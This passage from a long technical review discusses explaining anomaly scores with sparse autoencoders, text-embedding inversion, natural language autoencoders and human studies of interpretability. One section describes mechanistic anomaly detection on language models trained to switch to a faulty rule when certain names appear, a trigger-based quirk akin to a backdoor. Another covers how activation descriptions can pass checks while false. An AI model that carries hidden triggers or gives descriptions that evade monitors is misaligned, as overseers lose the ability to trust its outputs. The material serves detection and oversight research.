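De Santis and colleagues also found that a dictionary fits new pictures less well than those it learned from. On MVTec-AD, the average squared error was 30 on the calibration pictures and 52 on the test pictures. On RobustAD, which had far more calibration pictures, the errors were 25 and 26. Part of the gap on MVTec-AD is ordinary overfitting to a small sample, but whatever the cause, the dictionary is less useful for naming a new defect. De Santis and colleagues kept the remainder in the edited score partly because future anomalies need not resemble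 those in the calibration set. The detector can still flag such an anomaly, but the list of names will not describe it.

The position paper by Peng and colleagues appears to contradict this argument, since they recommend sparse autoencoders specifically for discovering unknown concepts. They base this view on earlier results, in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods when the researcher named the concept in advance, as in detecting whether a text mentions it. In one evaluation with 113 such tasks, classifiers built on sparse features did not beat classifiers built directly on a language model's vectors. Peng and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original vector. Sparse autoencoders succeeded when the task was to find the concept itself, such as identifying which properties of a headline predict how many people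 click on it.

However, they use "unknown" to mean unknown to the researcher. A researcher may know the concept of surprise without having guessed that it predicts clicks. The concept may also already be present in the model's vectors, and the autoencoder is used to identify it. In their examples, the concept also occurs in the data from which the dictionary was learned.

The two claims are therefore compatible. De Santis and colleagues' "flipped packet label" is a good example of discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense. Nobody specified that feature in advance, but the autoencoder could learn it because some calibration pictures contained flipped labels. Without those pictures, there would have been no particular reason for the dictionary to include it. An autoencoder can find a reason for a score that nobody thought of, but it is much less likely to do so if the feature involved wasn't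 needed to represent its training data.

This limit has two exceptions. First, some anomalies are new combinations of familiar things. A dictionary learned from ordinary faces could have entries for "brown eye" and "black eye", which together are enough to describe a face with one of each. Second, the dictionary can come from a much broader collection than one factory's normal data. An autoencoder trained on millions of varied photographs would probably have entries for rust and cracks, even if the factory had never produced a rusty part. This works only if the encoder registers rust, and a name such as "rust" would still need a rescoring test on the factory's own parts.

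An engineer can also retrain the dictionary once similar anomalies have accumulated, adapting Peng and colleagues' procedure for headlines. She would train an autoencoder on the residuals of several thousand past inputs, select the features that best predict a high score, and have a language model name them. This would explain the detector's general behavior more than any single alarm. A new type of anomaly would also go unnamed until it had occurred often enough for the dictionary to learn a feature for it, by which time it would no longer be new.

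### Wrong names and unreliable features

A feature's name can be wrong because the language model described the examples incorrectly, which a better prompt may correct. It can also be wrong because the feature has no consistent meaning, and fixing that requires a new dictionary.

The most detailed study of these failures is *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which checks the names of 16,384 sparse features from Gemma 2, an open language model. Its figures may not carry over to pictures. Three language models independently named each feature. Three experts then judged a sample of features by comparing the names with text that activated them, and a simple classifier extended each expert's judgments to the rest.

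According to these results, the names described between 45% and 51% of the features well. Most of the others had no coherent pattern in their examples, so no name could have been right. In only a minority of the failures did the language models miss a pattern that was there. These percentages are rough because each expert assigned a final category to only about 100 features, and the classifier labeled the rest. On a reference set of 233 features, the classifier's labels were much less accurate than the experts'.

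Automatic checks often missed features that had no coherent pattern. The usual check gives a second language model a feature's name and asks it to pick out the examples that activate the feature. When Kim and colleagues used only the scores from such checks to decide which names were good, the procedure classified 58% of the reference-set features without a coherent pattern as well explained. The reference set contains many difficult cases, and one of the researchers settled its labels with help from a language model, so the rate for typical features may be lower.

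Some faults in a set of features don't show when each feature is examined alone. One feature responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both names were accurate, but the division between the features was arbitrary. A feature for scratches could similarly fail to respond to scratches near the edge of a part, in which case its inactivity would be poor evidence that the part has no scratch. This matters for methods like SAID, where a missing feature can partly explain a low similarity.

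A feature can also have a clear meaning and still be irrelevant to the question. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests the features of a small language model for relevance by giving each one a decoy, which has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the outcome. A feature passes only if it predicts the outcome better than its decoy by a margin intended to keep false discoveries below 10%. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed as predictors of whether a film review was positive or negative.

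The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A feature that responds to actors' names may be genuine and still fail a test about sentiment. The method also assumes the activations follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for numbers that are often zero. The test could still be useful for anomaly detection, with "defective" or "high score" as the outcome, because someone who searches thousands of features for a reason will find a few that fit by chance.

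The encoder also needs a control. Even a network with random weights gives similar vectors to similar pictures, so a dictionary trained on those vectors may contain features whose top examples share a visible theme. Szegedy and colleagues found coherent-looking pictures along random directions of a trained network. De Santis and colleagues' random edits change which features the method suppresses, but they always use a trained encoder. An engineer could test how much of a name comes from what the encoder has learned by repeating the whole procedure with random encoder weights. If the names pass the same automatic checks about as often, passing those checks is not evidence that the features reflect anything the encoder learned.

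Peng and colleagues worry less about unreliable features, because people can check a name without using the feature that suggested it. If an autoencoder feature leads an inspector to suspect that glare raises the scores of cans, the inspector can mark by eye which of a few hundred photographs show glare, then compare the scores of cans with and without it. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the feature responded to every case of glare. It might still mislead if cans with glare also tend to have dents, so it does not replace a rescoring test.

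## Reading text embeddings and language-model activations in words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector, called an activation, for every token at each layer. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence or document, which an encoder typically gets by pooling the token vectors. A detector can score either kind of vector with the same formulas it uses for pictures. For example, a bank could embed 10,000 ordinary customer messages and use the Mahalanobis distance to flag new messages that are unlike them.

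A bank employee who reads a message flagged as anomalous may see nothing odd about it. Marking the words that contributed most to the score would help a little, but it wouldn't show whether the topic, tone or spelling was unusual. A score computed on a language model's activations may also reflect something not in the text, such as how the model arrived at its answer.

### Answers produced for an unusual reason

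Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, set out the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. A model may give answers that look fine to its supervisors but depend on cues they don't know about. To catch such answers, engineers record the model's activations on answers they trust and flag any later answer whose activations look different. They don't have to guess in advance what the cues might be.

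Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained both models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from a group that included "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from a group that included "Bob". The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to tell the two kinds of prompt apart on hard questions with new names.

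Mahalanobis distance on the activations gave an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, but the AUROC varied widely between subjects. The table gives the average over all the detectors tried.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

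Llama had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on the population and sentiment questions, so there was a difference to detect, but its detectors did no better than guessing.

Where detection worked, a high score meant only that the activations differed from those on easy Alice questions. The difference may have come from the faulty rule or from the name. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the data that used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", which suggests that the detectors had partly picked up on the names. Adding more names reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the models had to learn which names belong together.

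The Mistral detector also did slightly better on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer (0.828) than on those where it doesn't (0.790), so it was not simply responding to wrong answers. A detector of unusual reasons should show this pattern, but a detector of unusual names would too.

One of the detectors counts the sparse features that are active on a new prompt but were never active on the trusted ones. A list of those features would be a faithful explanation of the score, because the score is the length of the list. On Llama, this count did about as well as Mahalanobis distance (0.737). However, Johnston and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the original models, before the training with names, so the autoencoders may have no feature for the faulty rule.

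### Recovering a text from its embedding

Inversion works better for short texts than for most pictures. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a method called Vec2Text, which proceeds by repeated correction:

1. A language model called the inverter writes a first guess from the embedding alone.
2. The original encoder embeds this guess.
3. A second language model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two and the tokens of the guess. It writes a new guess.
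4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. In the version that *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal* (2026) applies to newer commercial encoders, they stop when the cosine similarity to the target no longer improves.

After one correction, the guesses' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 or 0.97 to the target embedding, but at most 5.2% of the guesses matched the original text exactly. This shows that a text can have nearly the right embedding and still contain wrong words. With many more corrections and a search over several candidates, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word.

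Later work has mostly treated inversion as a privacy problem, since someone who steals a database of embeddings may be able to recover the text of the original documents. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the original study and examined adding noise to the embeddings as a defence. According to *ctELM* (2026), other researchers have also recovered text from the token vectors of BERT, an older language model.

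A perfect inversion, however, is of little use to the bank employee, because it returns the message she has already read. In the rock example, the geologist likewise needed the model's reconstruction as well as the composition to see that water was the surprise. The difference vector in step 3 compares the message with a guess at that message, not with normal messages, even though it looks like a residual.

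Suppose the flagged message is "Please send the refund for the hotel to my new account", with a score of 10. If the employee deletes "for the hotel", the score falls to 9.8. If she deletes "to my new account", it falls to 6. This rescoring test suggests that the mention of the new account contributes more to the score than the mention of the hotel. Vec2Text doesn't use the score, so it would return the same sentence even if the two results were swapped.

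She could also invert the vector that the model of normality predicted and compare the two texts. But that vector is a mixture of many messages, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. The corrector would return the closest sentence it could find, which might differ from the flagged message in ways unrelated to the score.

A successful inversion shows that the embedding preserves nearly every word. This makes the anomaly score harder to explain, because the employee can't rule out any part of the message as the cause.

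### Describing an activation in sentences

A language model can describe what an activation represents instead of recovering the text. Earlier systems of this kind learned to answer questions about activations, which required training data with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by checking whether the activation can be rebuilt from its description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that ordinary English here replaces a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary.

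A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Both first practise on summaries written by another language model. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a more accurate reconstruction, while the reconstructor also continues to learn. If $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the result is the fraction of variance explained:

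$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The practice stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

One case resembles what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with responses left in the original language. The descriptions were useful because they led the researchers to a cause they could confirm independently.

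Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every activation in a long conversation is impractical. An anomaly score that takes little compute could select the activations worth describing.

### How a false description can pass the check

An accurate reconstruction shows that the description contains information the reconstructor can use, but not that each sentence is true or even that people can read the description. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the practice stage, some early systems began to produce garbled text while their FVE rose. The finished systems don't seem to rely on a private code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

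A description can also pass by quoting the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for a full system whose verbalizer received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. A description could therefore repeat the end of the text, add a false claim about how the model was processing it, and still get a respectable FVE.

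False claims can improve the reconstruction if they are close to the truth. For example, one description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those on the right subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. They consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

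Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this weakness in one published system. The reconstructor matched activations to their own descriptions rather than to those of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly better than guessing. The test assumes that the original descriptions were true, and any errors in them would pull the result towards 50%, so the reconstructor may be somewhat better than this result suggests. But it could compare each description with the real activation, which a human reader can't do.

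For anomaly detection, omissions may be a bigger problem than false claims. Suppose an activation's squared distance from the average is 100, and the model of normality accounts for 90 of it. The remaining 10 is the squared length of the residual, which caused the alarm. A description that conveyed the normal part perfectly but omitted the residual would still recover 90% of the squared distance, more than the finished systems achieve on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scale all activations to the same length, so their descriptions can't be relied on to explain an alarm caused by an unusually long vector.

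An engineer can check a description for omissions by running the detector on the activation rebuilt from it. If the original activation scores high and the rebuilt one scores low, the description has left out the reason for the high score. A high score for the rebuilt activation is weaker evidence that the description includes the reason, because reconstruction errors also move a vector away from the normal ones.

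She can also test a single claim in a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". For an anomaly, the engineer would rescore the altered activation to see whether the score falls.

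Describing the residual itself might be better still. The closest work is *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes differences between activations in words and tests the method on word analogies and on comparisons between models. A verbalizer trained on whole activations may work poorly on residuals, as picture decoders did.

### What a language model can report about itself

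Asking the language model why it gave an answer would be simpler, but it may not be able to report the part of its activations that caused the alarm. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which internal representations a model can put into words. For each vocabulary token, they found the direction that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They define an activation's J-space component as the part that a small number of these directions can represent.

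In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component made up only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept's vector but largely determined what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped its representation for that of another sport. The new sport appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space components, compared with 5% when they swapped the other 93% of the vector.

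In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage with an anomaly, a sentence in French, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it processed a question about the passage. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", but it still correctly answered "Yes" when asked whether the passage switched languages partway through. The results were similar across eight passages. To answer the second question, the model evidently used information about the language that the swap had not changed.

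In this experiment, the language model itself did the detection, whereas an anomaly score is computed outside the model. But a measure such as Mahalanobis distance uses the whole activation, so much of what makes the score high could also lie outside the J-space. The model's account of its reasons might then be fluent but have little to do with the score.

Other methods may still be able to name what the model can't report. Gurnee and colleagues found that many sparse features outside the J-space concern grammar and bookkeeping, which people can describe. The measured share may also be too low, because the method assigns directions only to single tokens and many concepts need several. Some information also enters the J-space only when a question requires it. For example, the model broke lines in about the right place when it continued a text with fixed-width lines, but the number of characters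 didn't appear in the J-space during that task.

### A score built only from labelled features

All these methods try to explain a score after a detector has computed it. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead built the score from features that already had names. Their system detects AI-written text and isn't strictly an anomaly detector, because it learns from labelled examples of both human and AI text.

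They took sparse features from four layers of the language model Gemma 2 and had another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describe each one in up to 20 words. Gemini then used only the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 documents. If the rank correlation between predicted and actual strength was below 0.7, they discarded the feature. The detector computes

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i h_i\Bigr),$$

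where $h_i$ is the highest activation of feature $i$ anywhere in the document, $\beta_i$ is its learned weight, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Every term $\beta_i h_i$ belongs to a feature with a description, so this score, unlike that of De Santis and colleagues' industrial detector, has no unnamed remainder.

| Detector | AUROC, familiar kinds of text | AUROC, new kinds of text |
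|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 trained as a detector | 99.8% | 85.6% |
| Over 930 grammar and style features | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| All sparse features | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Only well-described sparse features | 96.9% | 95.3% |

Leaving out the poorly described features lowered performance by less than one point in both tests. On new kinds of text, the readable detector was also almost ten points better than the opaque one. But it replaces the opaque detector and does not explain it, so people can't use its reasons to justify a decision the opaque detector already made. When Dugan and colleagues took the features from Gemma after its training as a detector, the readable version had the same weakness on new texts as that model and reached only 82.4%.

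Dugan and colleagues also ran a rescoring test, in which Gemini paraphrased documents to remove one described feature at a time. They compared the change in the score with that feature's calculated contribution. For the detector in the last row of the table, the rank correlation was 0.54 on general texts and 0.80 on academic peer reviews, and the score changed in the predicted direction for 81% and 92% of features, respectively. The paraphrases also altered other features, so some of the disagreement may come from the edits rather than from wrong descriptions.

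The descriptions tend to be too broad. A feature might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello", but if "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the data, the description will be just "Tom" and still get a perfect result. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

An accurate description can show that a detector relies on a questionable feature. In a version trained on peer reviews, one of the strongest signs of AI authorship was a double colon after a bold heading, which occurred in over 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Dugan and colleagues let whoever runs the detector decide whether to keep such features. A person who formats reviews this way would get a higher score, but could at least find out why and contest it.

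## Whether people understand the explanations

Lee and Wagstaff saw a dark centre in the decoded residual of a yellow daisy, but they had built the method and knew which pictures the detector had already selected. An explanation is intelligible only if people without that background can also understand it and use it correctly, which has to be tested.

### What a test has to measure

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, defines the utility of an explanation as the gain in correct predictions:

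$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation}).$$

Suppose inspectors see two parts and have to say which one the detector scores higher. If they are right 75% of the time with heatmaps and 60% without them, the utility of the heatmaps is the difference, 0.15. Without a comparison group, the heatmaps would seem much more useful than they are, because inspectors could get most of those answers right by common sense.

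The survey also describes a measure that counts how many of a model's errors people can fix. Predicting a detector's output and making good decisions are different skills. If a shadow beside a part caused an alarm, an inspector who understands the explanation can predict that the next shadow will cause another one, and can also decide that the part is fine. When a scientist sorted rock spectra with the help of DEMUD's residuals, Wagstaff and colleagues measured only how well the scientist classified the rocks, not whether the scientist could predict DEMUD's next selection.

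Ratings of confidence or clarity can't replace either kind of test. Shirakawa and colleagues obtained realistic pictures from shuffled brain data. These pictures might well have received high ratings, but they contained no information about what the person had seen.

### The DEMUD-VIS user study

Lee and Wagstaff tested their explanations on members of the public. They used the first 20 pictures that DEMUD-VIS, their method for decoding residuals into pictures, selected from the set of mostly yellow objects. Participants saw the pictures in the order of selection and judged whether each one contained something new, given the pictures so far. They could answer "yes" (a new type of object), "some" (a new aspect of a known type), "minor" (unimportant details), "no" or "not sure / skip".

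Lee and Wagstaff assigned people at random to one of two surveys. One showed only the pictures, and the other added the decoded reconstruction, labelled "known content", and the decoded residual, labelled "new content". They expected the explanations to produce fewer "not sure" answers and more "yes" answers. They advertised the survey online, at Columbia University and at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and received 399 responses, 280 of them complete, in two months.

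| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Completed surveys | 159 (80%) | 121 (61%) |
| Average time | 366 seconds | 457 seconds |
| "Not sure" answers | 9 of 3,180 | 30 of 2,420 |

The difference in time was not statistically significant. Participants with explanations answered "not sure" about four times as often as those without (p = 0.00003), although Lee and Wagstaff had predicted fewer such answers with explanations.

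That p-value may be too small if the test treated all 5,600 answers as independent. One participant who chose "not sure" for every picture would account for 20 of the 30 answers. Participants could also choose "not sure" to skip a question, so some of these answers may reflect impatience rather than doubt. Only 0.7% of all answers were "not sure", which suggests that most people felt able to judge these pictures with or without help.

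The unequal dropout is a more serious problem. About 200 people started each survey, but roughly 40 dropped out of the one without explanations and nearly 80 dropped out of the one with them. Lee and Wagstaff take this as a sign that the explanations demanded more effort or persistence. Those who finished the survey with explanations also tended to have more education, so the two groups were no longer comparable, even though people had been assigned at random.

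Suppose, for example, that 60% of those who finished with explanations called a picture new, compared with 50% of those who finished without them. Depending on how the dropouts would have answered, the share among everyone who started could be anywhere from 37% to 76% with explanations and from 40% to 60% without. So the explanations could have raised the share or lowered it.

Overall, participants with explanations answered "yes" slightly more often, but not significantly so. The two groups differed on six individual pictures. With explanations, more people answered "yes" for three pictures of familiar classes:

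- corn with a green can
- a daisy with a yellow centre instead of a brown one
- very green bananas with a prominent stem

Fewer people answered "yes" for a daisy, an ear of corn and a spaghetti squash, each the first of its class to appear.

With 20 pictures and a threshold of 0.05, we would expect about one false positive. Six would be very unlikely by chance. The probability would be about 1 in 3,000 if the tests were independent, though they aren't quite, because the same people rated every picture. So the groups probably did differ, because of either the explanations or the dropout. But any one of the six differences could still be due to chance. A standard correction for 20 tests would lower the threshold to 0.0025, but Lee and Wagstaff don't give the exact p-values needed to apply it to these pictures.

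Whether the explanations helped depends on what the right answers were. Lee and Wagstaff count the additional "yes" answers as a success because the explanations made people more aware of differences within a class. But "yes" meant a new type of object, and a daisy with a yellow centre isn't one, so the right answer under the survey's wording was "some". The can might count as a new object, but the green bananas probably don't. The explanations made the right answer less common for the three pictures that did show a new class.

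Lee and Wagstaff suggest that people were confused at first and learned to read the explanations with practice. This fits the order of the pictures, since the three new classes came among the first six selections and the three familiar ones after the thirteenth. But because of that order, the effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of the kind of novelty. Perhaps the explanations always draw attention to small differences and away from large ones. Showing some participants the pictures in a different order, with the explanations recomputed to match, would have helped to settle this.

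People could also answer the question without understanding the detector, by comparing each picture with the earlier ones from memory. That would be impossible in a collection of a million pictures. A better question would have a correct answer that depends on the score. For example, participants could see two edited copies of the daisy, one with a yellow centre and one with shorter petals, and say which edit lowers the novelty score more.

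### Revealing features one at a time

Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, used a task with known correct answers but simulated the people. The intended user is a security analyst who receives an alarm described by many measurements and has to decide whether the threat is real. The explanation is an ordered list of features, revealed to the analyst one at a time until she is sure. The fewer features she needs to recognise a true anomaly, the better the explanation.

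The method they recommend adds, at each step, the feature that makes the visible part of the input least probable under the detector's density $f$:

$$e_i=\arg\min_j f(x_{e_1},\dots,x_{e_{i-1}},x_j).$$

In the rock example, with the Gaussian model used for the Mahalanobis distance, the wet rock's water is five standard deviations above average, while its iron and silica are each about one above. The explanation shows water first, and the geologist needs no other feature. A rock with the values (13, 46, 2) would take two steps. Its slightly high iron and slightly low silica are each unremarkable, but together they break the rule that iron and silica rise and fall together.

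Siddiqui and colleagues simulated the analyst with random forests, classifiers made of many decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each combination of features, using the true labels of normal and anomalous items. The analyst "recognises" an anomaly once the forest for the visible features puts its probability of being normal below a threshold. They averaged the results over thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

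The evaluation used more than 10,000 test sets, built from seven datasets with 3 to 11 features each. All the proposed methods needed fewer features than a random order did. On a larger set of network intrusions with 41 features, the recommended method needed about one feature on average.

They also tried ranking features by how much more normal the input looks without them, which resembles a rescoring test. This was never significantly better and sometimes much worse. They suspect that removing one feature often changes the score too little to give a clear ranking. If an input is abnormal in several ways, removing one leaves the others.

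The simulation is a fair way to compare orderings of the same features, and it allowed far more trials than any study with people. But it can't show whether people understand an explanation, because a random forest can use "coordinate 2,817" as easily as "water". If Siddiqui and colleagues had used the coordinates of an embedding, the simulated analyst might have needed only two or three of them, and the explanation would have scored well even though no person could understand it.

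The forests had also learned from labelled anomalies, which a real analyst may never have seen. The measure covers only true anomalies, so it does not penalise an explanation that persuades the analyst to treat a harmless outlier as a threat. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that the results may depend on the type of classifier that stands in for the analyst, and they left tests with other types for later work.

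### Synthetic pictures and real examples

Feature visualisation searches for a synthetic picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. Studies of it have used human participants and could check their answers, because researchers can compute a network's response to a picture. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether these synthetic pictures help people predict what a unit responds to.

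Participants saw nine reference pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either synthetic pictures or photographs, and a control condition had none. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were right close to 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs than with synthetic pictures. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic references and 91% with photographs, and experts did no better than laypeople.

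The participants' impressions would have been a poor substitute for these measurements. The synthetic pictures clearly helped them, but their ratings of how intuitive the pictures were varied greatly and were neutral on average. The researchers' intuitions were also unreliable, since Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had found the right answer. Units singled out as especially interpretable were not significantly easier for participants than random ones.

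Participants can solve this task with only a rough idea of what a unit responds to. If all the reference photographs show dogs, a participant will choose the photograph with a dog, even if the unit responds only to eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore asked people to predict the effect of a change, as in a rescoring test, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a square patch in each. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

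| Reference pictures | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

In the harder task, the references raised accuracy by only about seven points, and the kind of reference hardly mattered. A simple rule that ignores the references and chooses the copy in which the main object is still visible reached 63%. The two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low accuracy. But some units were much easier than others, and a square patch can't always isolate the property that matters. Even so, 92% accuracy on the easier task evidently didn't mean that people knew which part of a picture a unit responds to.

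Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, returned to the easier task on a much larger scale. They collected over 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed quality checks, on 767 units from nine networks. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks. The newest networks were no easier to interpret than the much older GoogLeNet, and possibly harder. Synthetic pictures were more helpful for an adversarially trained network than for its standard version, but still less helpful than photographs.

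They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. Participants compared photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, rather than the most extreme ones, with weakly activating counterparts. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. This matters for anomaly explanations because a residual can consist of many moderate departures, and a unit's most extreme examples may be a poor guide to those. Units that respond to only a few pictures were not reliably easier to interpret, so sparseness alone may not make a feature understandable.

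None of these experiments involved an anomaly score or a decoded residual. But the results suggest that anyone who proposes a generated picture as an explanation should compare it with a real example, such as the nearest normal patch in PatchCore's memory bank.

The covered-copy task could be adapted for a factory. An engineer would make two edited copies of a flagged photograph and ask inspectors which copy has the lower anomaly score. Some inspectors would see a heatmap, some a decoded picture, some a normal counterpart and some only the photograph. If the true accuracies of two groups were 60% and 67%, she would need roughly 740 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She would need more answers in practice, because answers from the same inspector are not independent.

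### Language models as judges

Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing every unit of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so that others could develop automatic measures and check them against human answers. Many researchers now use a language model in place of human judges, often without checking its answers against human ones.

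GPT-5.5 named SAID's sparse features and also judged, under lenient instructions, whether the names fitted each picture. Karmacharya and colleagues report no comparison with human judges.

The results use two measures. "Concept agreement" is the share of names that fit the picture. "Layer agreement" is the share of layers in which at least one of the three most active features has a fitting name, which is much easier to achieve. If each name fitted a random picture 30% of the time, independently of the others, a layer would have at least one fitting name 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

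Both measures show whether a name is true of a picture, but a true name doesn't necessarily explain the score. A vague name such as "objects with visible texture" would fit almost every picture, so it wouldn't help anyone predict which ones SAID will flag. Using human judges to decide whether a name is true of a picture would have the same problem. To test whether people understand the explanations, Karmacharya and colleagues could show them the names for two pictures and ask which picture has the lower similarity score.

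A human check of the judge is still worth having. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which also uses a language model (GPT-4o) to rate sparse features, compares the model's annotations with those of people. Raw agreement can be misleading in such a comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends Cohen's kappa for measuring whether people interpret an explanation consistently, and it works equally well for a person and a model:

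$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a lenient model and a lenient person each accept 90% of names, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17. People don't always agree with each other either. In the task with covered copies, average kappas between participants were no higher than 0.40.

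The test items can also give away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common check for features of language models, in which a judge reads a feature's description and a snippet of text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen took 500 features of GPT-2, an early language model, from Neuronpedia, a website that stores the results of such checks.

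Most snippets that activated a feature were cut to put the strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on snippets that activate the feature and snippets that don't. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program code. When the marks on non-activating snippets were placed at random, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, and its lead was no longer significant. A rule that only counted the marks did not depend on their positions and reached 0.969.

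Chen also proves a limit for all rules of this kind. If a rule sees only the marks, its balanced accuracy can't exceed

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\bigr).$$

Here $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of the marks on activating and non-activating snippets. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. If the only difference is that the middle token is marked in 95% of activating snippets and 5% of non-activating snippets, the limit is ½(1 + 0.9) = 0.95. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, the limit is 0.5, and a judge has to read the text to do better than chance.

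This doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed the middle token in the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer (16 per model). But if a judge can get a high score without reading the description, the score is weak evidence that the description is good.

Shuffling the descriptions is a simple control. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that predicted how strongly 49 features would respond to each token in ordinary text cut at random positions. The correlation with the true activations was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the predictions depended on the descriptions. Karmacharya and colleagues could run the same control by pairing each picture with the names from another picture. If GPT-5.5 accepted 60% of the shuffled names, 70% agreement with the right ones would be much less impressive.

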